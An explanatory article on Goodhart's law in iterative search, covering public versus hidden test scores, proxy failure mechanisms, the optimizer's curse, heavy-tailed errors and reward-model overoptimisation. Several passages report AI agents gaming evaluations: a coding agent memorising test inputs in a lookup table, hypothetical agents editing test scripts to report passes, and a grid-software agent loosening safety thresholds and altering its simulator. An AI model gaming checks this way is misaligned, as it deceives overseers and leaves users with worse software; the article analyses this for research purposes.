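# Goodhart's law in iterative search: why public scores and real improvement come apart over many steps

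## What is a proxy, and what does Goodhart's law claim?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it to guide their decisions. The British economist Charles Goodhart made it in 1975 in a remark about monetary policy, and writers on education, medicine, management and machine learning have since adopted it. In iterative search, a computer proposes a candidate, scores it, keeps it if the score is good enough and builds the next candidate on what it kept. The law is highly relevant to this process because the score often rises faster than the quality it is meant to measure.

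*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes 30 programming tasks for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. In one task, the agent must build a small database that answers queries in SQL, the standard language for querying tables of data. It receives a written specification, starter code with empty functions and a set of visible tests. Each test checks one SQL feature, such as JOIN, which combines two tables, or GROUP BY, which gathers rows into groups. The agent can run these tests after every edit and use the failures to revise its code until its budget runs out. The researchers then run tests that the agent never saw, which combine the same features, for instance in a single query that joins two tables, groups the result and then filters the groups.

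What the user wants is a database that works. That is the *intended objective*, and nobody can measure it directly, because it covers every query anyone might ever send. The share of tests passed is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the search optimises instead. The *public score* is the proxy value that the search sees and selects on, here the pass rate on the visible tests (papers also call it the validation or visible score). The *private score* is the pass rate on the hidden tests, which the researchers use to estimate the intended objective. One round of proposing a candidate, scoring it and deciding whether to keep it is a *search step*. The *public–private gap* of a candidate c is then

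Δ(c) = public score(c) − private score(c)

with both scores on the same scale. A database that passes 57 of 60 visible tests and 63 of 90 hidden ones has a public score of 95%, a private score of 70% and a gap of 25 percentage points.

How far the scores separate depends partly on *optimisation pressure*, or how strongly the process has selected for the proxy. One measure of pressure is the number of candidates tried or steps taken. The simplest form of selection is *best-of-n*, which draws n candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest public score. A larger n means more pressure. Language model researchers often use *KL divergence* instead, which measures how far the distribution of selected outputs has moved from the starting distribution. It is zero if selection hasn't changed the distribution.

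### Goodhart's statement and Strathern's

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so many of them set targets for the quantity of money. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975, many of those relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a blog, Goodhart recalled that the breakdowns looked worst for the quantities the banks had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

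The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, where she drew on earlier work by Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less you can learn from it about any particular student.

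The two sentences make different claims, though people quote them as if they were the same. Goodhart's is about how a relationship between two quantities tends to weaken under pressure. Applied to the database, it predicts that the link between passing visible tests and being a good database will weaken as the search pushes on the tests. Strathern's is about whether a measure can still distinguish between things, and it has no hedge. On her account, a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Her sentence fits a search in which every version passes all the visible tests, so the score no longer ranks them. That can happen even if all the versions are excellent, in which case nobody is worse off. Neither sentence includes the further claim that the thing people wanted gets worse, which needs its own evidence.

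### Four mechanisms in one search

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. It describes a "regulator" who cannot act on the goal, G, and so accepts only options whose metric, M, exceeds some threshold. Here the regulator is the designer of the search and the options are versions of the database. The paper also mentions evolutionary selection, in which each generation of candidates comes from the survivors of the last, much as in an iterative search.

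In *regressional* Goodhart the metric is the goal plus random noise:

M = G + noise

Choosing a high M therefore means choosing both a high G and lucky noise. Two versions of the database may be equally sound, but if one happens to handle the test author's 60 queries better, the search keeps it, and its score overstates its quality. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every imperfect metric has this effect. It is mild, though, because in their model a stricter threshold still brings a better G on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It rates this variant as the easiest to counter, by using Bayes' rule, which here means expecting less of the winner than its score suggests. This corrects the estimate, but the choice of winner still depends partly on luck.

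*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a search moves outside the range in which anyone checked the metric. Early in the search, a version that passes more tests is nearly always a better database, because passing them takes a working parser and a working query engine. Near the top of the scale, it may be easier to gain the last few points by writing a separate patch for each feature, and patches that share no machinery fail when one query needs two of them. A program that scores 99% may then be a different kind of program from one that scores 70%. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute this either to a metric that simplifies the true relationship, with errors that grow towards the extremes, or to a relationship that changes past some point, as with a gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional and extremal variants to interpolation and extrapolation.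 The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

Suppose the designer notices that careful programmers write many internal checks, lines that halt the program when something looks wrong, and adds a bonus to the score for each check. The programmers' care produced both the checks and the good databases. A search can therefore earn the bonus by inserting 500 trivial checks without changing the query engine. This is *causal* Goodhart, in which two things are correlated but changing one does not change the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same structure in language models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model (a model trained to predict how people would rate an answer) may score longer answers higher, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. In the most direct case,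 which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, somebody sets the metric by hand, as when a teacher changes the grades.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims, and in this loop that party could be the coding agent. Its equivalent of the teacher's trick would be to write a "database" that recognises each visible query and returns a stored answer. Zhao and colleagues found something similar in another of their tasks, where the agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. The agent produced 2,900 lines built around a lookup table of memorised test inputs. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set adversarial effects aside because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might break down with stronger models. The memorised compiler suggests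 that the warning was justified, although the code alone doesn't show whether the agent had an aim at odds with the user's or simply took the shortest route to a pass.

A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the classification's "adversarial" category covers too much to be useful and that "regressional" does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection is fair for Strathern's sentence but less so for Goodhart's own case, where the central banks had picked, out of several ways of counting money, the one with the best record. The best record in a group is partly luck, so the chosen measure was likely to do somewhat worse afterwards even if nobody had changed their behaviour. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves stress that the variants often occur together.

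### Where a gap comes from

Someone looking at a gap of 25 points wants to know what would close it, and that depends on its source.

Part of it may be chance. The 60 queries are a small sample of the single-feature queries the test author could have written, and a program can do better on them than it would on the rest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, point out that in machine learning generally, people want accuracy on unseen data but compute average accuracy on a finite sample, which is already a proxy.

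Another part may be mismatch, a difference between what the tests measure and what the user wants. Tests of single features, however many there are, do not measure whether the features work together. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) distinguish these two sources, using "estimation error" for the error that comes from learning on a sample and "misspecification" for the difference between the stated objective and the developer's intent. Misspecification would remain even in a model that met its stated objective perfectly.

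Some invented numbers show how differently they respond to more testing. Say a database answers 99% of all possible single-feature queries correctly, but only 60% of queries that combine features, and combined queries are what the user will send. For a program that somebody fixed before drawing the tests, the standard error of a pass rate p on n independent tests is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.99 and n = 60, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. With 6,000 tests of the same kind, it falls to about 0.13 points. The 39-point difference between 99% and 60% does not change, because the larger suite only measures the wrong quantity more precisely.

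The formula also assumes that the tests had no influence on the program. A search breaks this assumption through *adaptive reuse*, which means choosing the next candidate based on earlier scores on the same test set. Small amounts of luck can then add up over many steps. More tests still help, but the number a long search needs has to be calculated separately.

The remaining source is leakage and tampering. In leakage, information about the tests gets into the candidate, as with the memorised compiler. In tampering, the candidate or the agent changes the scoring, for example by editing the test script so that it always reports a pass. Both produce an *exploit*, a change that raises the public score by an unintended route and leaves the intended objective no better. A larger visible test suite doesn't prevent either one. If the agent can read 6,000 tests instead of 60, it can build a longer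 lookup table, and the edited script will still report a pass on every test. Fresh hidden tests would expose the lookup table because the agent can't read them, and a few dozen would be enough.

*Reward hacking* usually means optimising a proxy without improving the intended objective, but studies differ in what they count. Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap, so a database with clumsy but legitimate code qualifies along with one made of stored answers, although only the second is an exploit.

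### Whether quality rises, stalls or falls

A growing gap is compatible with very different results for the user. In this invented run of the database search, the gap widens from each row to the next:

| After step | Public score | Private score | Gap (points) | Private score since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 70% | 10 | – |
| 40 | 95% | 78% | 17 | rose |
| 80 | 99% | 78% | 21 | stalled |
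| 120 | 100% | 66% | 34 | fell |

Between steps 10 and 40, the public score overstated the progress, but the progress was real and the search was worth running. The next 40 steps wasted computing time. The last 40 made the result worse, and the designer should go back to an earlier version. Telling these cases apart requires tracking the private score, because the gap between the public and private scores is not enough.

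El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, and *strong* when it is harmful. They define the two cases by the correlation between measure and goal among only the top-scoring candidates. As selection gets stricter, this correlation drops to about zero in the weak case and turns negative in the strong case. Which of these happens depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the case closest to the simple noise model, the correlation fades so slowly that selection remains useful for most purposes.

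Maier and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They argue that under strong optimisation the harmful case is plausibly the default, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. They rely on existing mathematical results and do not measure any search, and the normal case shows that an error does not necessarily lead to harm. Their claim about the turning point is harder to dismiss, because a designer rarely knows how a test suite's largest errors are distributed.

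### The private score is a proxy too

Zhao and colleagues go too far in writing that a gap of zero between visible and hidden test scores indicates that no hacking is happening. A database that passes half of the visible tests and half of the hidden ones has a gap of zero but is still a bad database. If neither suite checks what happens when the power fails during a write, a program that loses data can pass every test in both. Leakage can also close the gap, since both scores go to 100% if the agent can read the hidden tests.

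A positive gap also needs careful interpretation, because the hidden tests may be harder than the public ones. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* add no requirement beyond the specification, and for each task a reference program passes both suites. This shows that the tests are fair in the sense that a program can satisfy them, but not that the suites are equally hard. Queries that combine features are more demanding than queries that use one, so an honest but limited programmer would probably also do worse on them.

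El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe how proxies stand in for other proxies. Nobody can formalise "being a good scientist", so people look at the impact of the work, and since impact is also hard to measure, they count citations. Similarly, in the database example, the written specification is a proxy for the user's needs, the hidden tests are a proxy for the specification, and the visible tests are a proxy for the hidden ones. The public–private gap measures only the last of these links, and only while the private score plays no part in selection. If a designer runs the search twenty times and ships the version with the best hidden-test result, the private score has become another public score.

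## Why does choosing the top score overstate the gain, and when does it do harm?

Suppose a designer generates 100 versions of the database independently and keeps the one with the highest public score. As in regressional Goodhart, its lead is partly quality and partly luck. The same noise model shows how much comes from each. Let

M = G + ξ

where M is the public score, G is the real quality and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error in the score. Assume that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, with variances a and b. Setting both averages to zero makes every number relative to the average candidate.

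The sum of two independent normal quantities is also normal, so M has a standard deviation of √(a + b). Write e(n) for the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The best of n then has an expected public score of

E[M] = e(n) · √(a + b)

In this model, the best estimate of a candidate's quality is a fixed fraction of its score. The fraction is a/(a + b), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real quality. The designer selects on M alone, so the same fraction applies to the winner:

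E[G] = e(n) · a/√(a + b)

Subtracting gives the expected gap:

E[M − G] = e(n) · b/√(a + b)

With a = b = 1, so that quality and error vary equally, the numbers are:

| Candidates (n) | e(n) | Public score of the winner | Real quality of the winner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Half of the winner's apparent lead is luck, whatever the number of candidates n. The gap between the winner's score and its real quality more than doubles between 10 and 1,000 candidates, but the winner out of 1,000 is still better than the winner out of 10 by 1.2 standard deviations of real quality. So in this model, a widening gap is not a reason to stop searching. Diminishing returns are a better reason, because e(n) grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n). Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.68 standard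 deviations to the winner's quality, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.52.

More accurate tests shrink the gap and select a better winner. If the designer cuts the error variance to a quarter, the gap at n = 100 falls from 1.77 to 0.56, and the winner's real quality rises from 1.77 to 2.24.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts met the same problem when choosing between projects. A firm estimates the value of each project, funds the one with the highest estimate and tends to be disappointed. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name and showed that it occurs even when each project's estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. In the simplest case, three projects are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so on average the firm expects 0.85 and gets nothing. Smith and Winkler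 argue that such disappointments may explain why some decision makers distrust analysts' forecasts.

The result doesn't depend on normal distributions. For unbiased estimates of fixed true values,

E[highest estimate] ≥ highest true value ≥ E[true value of the chosen option]

The first inequality holds because the estimate for the truly best option equals that option's true value on average, and the highest estimate is never lower than that estimate. The second holds because no option is worth more than the best one. Both hold even when the estimates share errors, as they do when one test suite scores every candidate.

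A year later, in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) withdrew some of their figures because of a simulation error but kept the finding that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. An option that is far ahead will win regardless of the noise. For a search, this suggests that the curse is mild early on, when candidates differ widely, and worse once the surviving candidates are about equally good.

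Smith and Winkler's remedy is again a Bayesian correction, which shrinks each estimate towards the value expected before testing. It shrinks noisier estimates more, so it can change which candidate wins when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose real quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, candidate A scores 3 on a short test with an error variance of 3, and candidate B scores 2 on a long test with an error variance of 0.25. The shrunken estimates are 0.75 for A and 1.6 for B, so the designer should keep B. A blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), describes a similar Bayesian analysis in an article that the blogger co-wrote a year after Smith and Winkler's.

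Shrinkage works only if the designer has a fair idea of how the errors behave, especially the very large ones.

### How large errors change the result

Imagine that real quality runs evenly from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect), and that the designer accepts only candidates whose public score clears some bar m. A perfect candidate needs an error of at least m − 1 to get over, and a worthless one needs an error of at least m. Dividing the first probability by the second shows how well the bar separates them:

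| Type of error | Ratio at a bar of 3 | At 5 | At 10 | Average quality as the bar rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 17 | 110 | 14,800 | keeps rising towards 1 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | levels off |
| Power law, chance of exceeding x proportional to x^−2.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | rises, then falls back to 0.5 |

When errors are normal, raising the bar increasingly favours the perfect candidate, because it can pass with a smaller error and large normal errors are much rarer than slightly smaller ones. With exponential errors, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−λx), where 1/λ is the average error. A perfect candidate is therefore e^(−λ(m − 1))/e^(−λm) = e^λ times as likely to pass a bar of m as one with zero quality. This ratio doesn't depend on m, so once m is above 1, raising it removes good and bad candidates in the same proportion. El-Mhamdi and Hoang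 prove that average quality then stays constant. By their formula, it is about 0.90 if the average error is 0.1 and 0.58 if the average error is 1.

Power-law errors have a heavy tail, which means that very large values are much more common than in a normal distribution. With a score threshold of 10, a perfect candidate is only 30% more likely to pass than a worthless one, and with a threshold of 100, only 2.5% more likely. At that point, a high score carries almost no information about quality, so choosing by score is little better than choosing at random.

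The correlation between score and quality also turns negative among the candidates that clear the bar, which is El-Mhamdi and Hoang's criterion for a strong Goodhart's law. With this kind of error, candidates that clear the bar exceed it on average by an amount proportional to the error they needed to reach it. At a bar of 10, the worthless candidates exceed it by 6.7 on average and the perfect ones by 6.0, so the very highest scores belong disproportionately to worse candidates. Too much selection in this case erases the earlier gains, but it does not make the result worse than an unselected candidate.

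All of this assumes that quality has a ceiling, but real quality can also have a heavy tail, for example if one program in a thousand uses a new algorithm and runs fifty times faster. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the result then depends on whether quality or error has the heavier tail. If quality does, an extreme score most likely comes from an extremely good candidate, and the measure becomes more reliable as selection gets stronger. If error does, the correlation between score and quality eventually turns negative, but in the example they plot, this happens only when selection reaches roughly the top one in four million. A coding agent that tries a few thousand versions would stop long before that.

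They also offer a much stricter rule of thumb. A measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal may be unsafe for picking anything narrower than the top 49%, and safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This rule fits their case, where quality is capped and errors follow a power law, but it is far too strict as general advice. With normal errors, the equal-variance measure above has a correlation of only 0.71, yet picking the top one in 1,000 still improves the result. The late reversal in their other example also weakens the view of Maier and colleagues that harm is the likely default. Heavy-tailed errors make eventual harm possible, but whether a search reaches that point depends on the size of the errors, the tail of the quality distribution and the number of candidates.

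### Benign, weak and strong

In the normal model, the correlation between score and quality fades among the top 0.1% of candidates because their scores are nearly the same, and the small remaining differences are a poor guide to quality. The group as a whole is still far above average, so a weak correlation among the top scorers can be a misleading sign of trouble.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore classify cases mainly by where quality ends up as the bar rises:

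| Regime | What happens to real quality | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | goes to its maximum, and the score stays informative | heavy-tailed quality, thin-tailed error |
| Benign | goes to its maximum, though the correlation fades to zero | normal quality and error |
| Weak | stays below its maximum | capped quality, independent power-law error |
| Strong | goes to its minimum | errors that are largest for the worst candidates |

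The labels differ from those in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper from the year before. Capped quality with power-law errors counted as strong in that paper because the correlation turned negative, but it counts as weak here because quality returns to its average, not its minimum. The normal case was classed as a very weak Goodhart's law and is now classed as benign. The newer definitions are more useful to a designer, who cares more about the winner's quality than about a correlation.

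Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that error is independent of quality. Independence is convenient for the mathematics, but it is often implausible. A poor database may be exactly the one that relies on stored answers and so has the most inflated score. If quality and error are jointly normal with covariance c, the best of n has an expected quality of

E[G] = e(n) · (a + c)/√(a + b + 2c)

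When quality varies more than error (a > b), a + c is positive for every possible covariance, so selection always helps. Majka and El-Mhamdi work under this condition and find that dependence between quality and error leaves the regime benign. When error varies more than quality, a + c can be negative, and then each extra candidate lowers the expected quality of the winner. But a + c is also the covariance between score and quality across all candidates, so the designer would see the negative relationship in an ordinary sample before selecting anything. A jointly normal model therefore cannot describe a proxy that works at first and fails later.

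Heavy tails combined with dependence can produce that reversal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, quality is never negative and low-quality candidates tend to receive the largest errors. As the bar m rises, the average quality of the accepted candidates falls towards zero, its minimum, in proportion to 1/m^(b − 1), where b now stands for the shape of the error's tail and a higher b means a lighter tail. Doubling the bar divides average quality by four when b = 3 and by sixteen when b = 5. The lighter tail therefore does more damage, whereas it does less when errors are independent. A lighter tail produces fewer enormous errors, but in this construction they belong even more reliably to the worst candidates.

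El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme example, in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have heavier tails for worse candidates. As selection gets stricter, the average quality of the selected candidates falls without limit. A designer who measured the average error and its variance, even separately for good and bad candidates, would see nothing wrong.

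El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it has already shown them. The measure underestimated how quickly this happens, but across the range of settings they tried, it had a correlation of 0.8 with the users' real satisfaction. Among 100,000 settings they then drew, the best gave a real satisfaction of 56,539, while the one with the highest measure gave 986, less than 2% of that. They do not regard this toy model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that even a correlation as high as 0.8 puts no useful limit on how bad the top-scoring setting can be.

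### One exploit in a thousand

A search over programs can have the same problem without any power law, if a few candidates contain an exploit. Suppose 999 candidates in 1,000 receive a public score equal to their real quality, which follows a standard normal distribution. The remaining one gets the highest possible public score, perhaps because it overwrites the file of test results, but its real quality is average.

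If the n candidates include no exploit, the designer gets the best of n honest ones, worth e(n). If they include at least one, it wins, and the designer gets an average candidate worth zero. The chance of drawing no exploit is 0.999^n, so

E[G] = 0.999^n · e(n)

| Candidates (n) | Chance of no exploit | Best honest candidate | Expected real quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
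| 100 | 90.5% | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 3.24 | 1.19 |

Expected quality peaks at about 2.28, at around 135 candidates. Searching 1,000 candidates takes ten times the work of searching 100 and yields about half the expected quality. If exploits were ten times rarer, the peak would move to roughly 900 candidates.

These are averages over many searches. In a single search, quality drops suddenly. The search returns an excellent candidate until it draws an exploit, and then it returns that mediocre candidate because its score is perfect.

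Checking the proxy beforehand would probably not help. If an exploit scores 5 on this scale, the correlation between score and quality across all candidates is still about 0.99. A designer who carefully inspected 200 random candidates would have an 82% chance of seeing no exploit. Inspecting the winner takes much less work and is much more informative, because selection brings the exploit to the top.

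The outcome also depends on how bad the exploit is. If the exploit's real quality is q instead of zero, the expected result becomes 0.999^n · e(n) + (1 − 0.999^n) · q. If q = −3, meaning the exploit does damage, the top scorer of 1,000 has an average real quality of about −0.7, which is worse than picking at random.

### Selection without a loop

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) reports a test close to this example. Smith, an independent researcher and not the Smith of the optimizer's curse, had an AI agent write programs that search for DNA motifs, which are short recurring patterns where proteins called transcription factors attach to DNA. The public score came from 15 synthetic datasets. The private score came from real DNA for 53 transcription factors. It measured how often a program ranked a true binding sequence above a background one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

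Most of the study compares versions of an iterative agent, but Smith also collected two pools of one-shot programs. A fresh agent wrote each program from a prompt, in one attempt and without feedback. One pool had 114 programs from a long prompt that walks the agent through hypotheses and predictions. The other had 88 from a prompt without that procedure, and Smith obtained private scores for 83 of them. Smith imitated best-of-N by drawing N programs from a pool, keeping the one with the highest public score and looking up how it did on real DNA, then averaging the results over 5,000 repetitions for each N.

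As N grew, the chosen program got worse on real DNA in the long-prompt pool, while in the other pool it got better and then levelled off. The difference came from one program, which had the highest public score of all 114 but failed badly on real DNA. Larger draws were more likely to include that program, and it was chosen whenever it was drawn.

Smith concludes that the loop does not cause the failure, since selection alone can produce it without iteration. That follows, but the evidence is weaker than 5,000 repetitions might suggest, because they all reuse the same 114 programs and so add nothing about how common such failures are. One failure among 197 programs is compatible with a true rate from about one in 8,000 to one in 36. By the arithmetic of the rare exploit, a search could safely try hundreds of candidates at the lowest rate but should stop after a handful at the highest.

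The two pools also show the limits of the normal model. If public scores in the first pool were normally distributed, with its average of 0.764 and standard deviation of 0.074, the expected best of 15 would be 0.89. Smith's resampling gave 0.846, so very high public scores are rarer than under a normal distribution. Selecting on the public score would have missed the best one-shot program on real DNA, which scored 0.876 there but had a public score of only 0.802, about half a standard deviation above its pool's average.

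The failure can happen without iteration, but Smith's other results suggest that iteration can make it worse. No one-shot program had a public score above 0.87. One looped run reached 1.02 (the scale extends slightly past 1), and three programs from its beginning, middle and end scored 0.816, 0.844 and 0.699 on real DNA. Smith also ran three code-evolution frameworks, which keep a population of programs, mutate them and select the best. Their last programs had public scores near 1.0 but scored 0.58 to 0.60 on real DNA or found no motifs, although programs from the middle of the same runs had done well.

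Elsewhere, a higher public score brought no improvement on real DNA. Agents with the shortest prompt averaged a public score of 0.89, compared with 0.79 for those with the full procedure, but the best programs from the two groups scored 0.874 and 0.877 on real DNA. All of these results come from one task and one language model, GLM-4.7.

### What the score leaves out

A mismatch between the score and what the user wants can also do harm without any exploit or unlucky error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent working for a person who values several attributes of the world, where the agent's objective includes only some of them. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such incomplete objective indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

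A two-attribute example shows how this can happen. Suppose a team divides 10 units of effort between the database's speed, s, and its safety against data loss, d, so that s + d = 10. The user's utility is ln(s) + ln(d), but the score measures only speed. The team starts at s = 2 and d = 8, where utility is 2.77. Moving effort from safety to speed always raises the score, but it raises utility only until the even split, where utility peaks at 3.22. At s = 9 utility is 2.20, which is below the starting point, and at s = 9.99 it is −2.30. It falls without limit as safety approaches zero.

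Three conditions in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's setting make this possible, and real searches meet them to different degrees. The first is an incomplete objective, which nearly every search has. For example, no test suite covers everything a user might care about, including readability, security and maintenance costs.

Another condition is that limited resources force the attributes to compete, which is only partly true in searches. A cache that makes a database faster may increase the risk of losing data, but fixing a faulty query parser can improve both speed and reliability. Such shared improvements may be common early in a search, and competition becomes more likely once the search has used them up.

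Indefinite optimisation is the least realistic of the three. Searches run out of budget, and many scores have a maximum. Once every visible test passes, sacrificing data safety can't raise the pass rate any further, whereas a score for raw speed improves with every millisecond saved. An open-ended metric is therefore riskier than a pass rate if it omits something important. The example also depends on utility that can fall without limit. A user who can discard a bad database and restore the old one loses only a limited amount.

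Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that utility improves if the objective can refer to the full state of the world, or if the person can update it over time. In the example, a designer who noticed at s = 6 that safety was declining could add a crash test and continue the search from there.

### Very large outcome spaces

Updating the score after each discovered failure works only while the failures are harmless enough to learn from. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent so capable that the first failure could be a disaster. In its example, a hypothetical coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits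 the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

The designer could forbid either trick after thinking of it. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list, and their first theorem puts a number on how much a safe score would have to specify:

I ≥ D/p

I is the information, in bits, that the score carries about what the designer really wants. The quantity p measures how reachable outcomes are. For each outcome, one asks how likely a capable agent would be to bring it about if it tried, and p is the largest of those chances. D measures how hard it is to hit a safe outcome by accident:

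D = t · log₂(t/u) + (1 − t) · log₂((1 − t)/(1 − u))

Here t is the value below which the designer would call the result catastrophic, and u is the average value that results when a capable agent pursues an arbitrary objective, plus half a standard deviation.

Dividing by p makes sense if the score is a ranking of outcomes and the agent takes the highest-ranked outcome it can reach. If each outcome is reachable only one time in a million, the designer needs about a million safe outcomes at the top of the ranking. Otherwise the agent passes over the outcomes the designer ranked correctly and takes one of the rest, which are ranked arbitrarily.

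Whether the required information is too much depends on the inputs. With t = 0.5, u = 0.01 and p = one in a million, D is 2.33 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. That is not too much, although the bound is only a minimum and meeting it would not guarantee safety. Marklund and colleagues consider far larger amounts. They define an outcome as the entire future record of prompts, data and logs, and suggest that each might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. For D alone to reach a terabyte at t = 0.5, u would have to be about 1/2^(16 trillion). This may be the right order of magnitude for an arbitrary arrangement of the world, but it is an illustration and nobody has measured it.

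A search that scores programs by their test pass rate clearly meets one of the theorem's several premises, which is that the score must depend only on outcomes and not on how the agent reached them.

It also assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected score. No real search does this. A search that tries 1,000 programs covers a tiny part of the possibilities and will never find most of the strategies that would earn a perfect score for terrible behaviour. More capable agents come closer to meeting this assumption, which is why Marklund and colleagues attribute the danger to competence. An agent making random changes to the grid's software would hardly ever get one accepted.

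Another premise is that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't learn about one outcome from another. This fits iterative search poorly, because iterative search builds on the best candidate so far, and that works because a small change to a good program usually gives another fairly good program. If real quality were independent from one candidate to the next, building on the winner would be no better than starting again, and private scores would not rise steadily over a run. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their second theorem lets outcomes fall into groups, with the same value within a group and independent values between groups. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the chance of reaching the most reachable group.

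They argue that grouping does not help much, because similar outcomes can usually be reached in the same circumstances, so a group is about as hard to reach as any one of its members. This is the weakest step in the argument when it is applied to ordinary software. A broad group such as "the database answers queries correctly and nothing else changes" contains a huge number of detailed futures, and a competent agent could nearly always reach one of them. Since the bound uses the most reachable group, one group like this is enough to bring p close to one, so that dividing by p has little effect. The premise is more plausible for an agent that runs a power grid for years, because weather, demand and other people's decisions determine which futures it can reach.

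The theorem also assumes that what the designer values is independent of what the environment makes possible. This assumption too is doubtful for most software, since people usually ask for things they have some reason to think a program can do.

In a third theorem, Marklund and colleagues penalise the agent for moving away from its starting behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. They assume that some of the starting policies that looked equally good in advance are better than others. Then, however few bits the designer can communicate, there is some score and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than its starting point. They call this Goldilocks' law. The proof does not show whether a given test suite is one of the scores that work, or how much optimisation against it would still help.

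## How does the true result change as optimisation pressure rises?

The most careful measurements of how much optimisation helps, and when it starts to do harm, come from experiments on language models. Researchers can easily generate thousands of answers to one question and score them all automatically.

The score comes from a reward model. To build one, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then adjusts the model until its scores, R, reproduce those choices as well as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula:

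P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%.

A designer can use the finished reward model in two ways. Best-of-n uses the scores to choose among the language model's answers and leaves the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the language model in many small updates that make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure, from comparisons to updates, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

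### Putting both methods on one axis

One method spends samples and the other spends training steps, so comparing them requires a common measure of pressure. KL divergence provides one. If π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before optimisation and π(y) is its probability afterwards, then

KL = average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from π

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If every answer the optimised system gives is ten times as likely as it was before optimisation, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

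For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. Rank all possible answers by score and let u be the fraction that a given answer beats. For a random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the winner of n draws, it has density n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

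Ten samples give 1.4 nats and 1,000 samples give 5.9.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the designer draws. The formula is nearly exact when the same answer hardly ever appears twice, which is usually true of long answers but not of one-word answers. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats.

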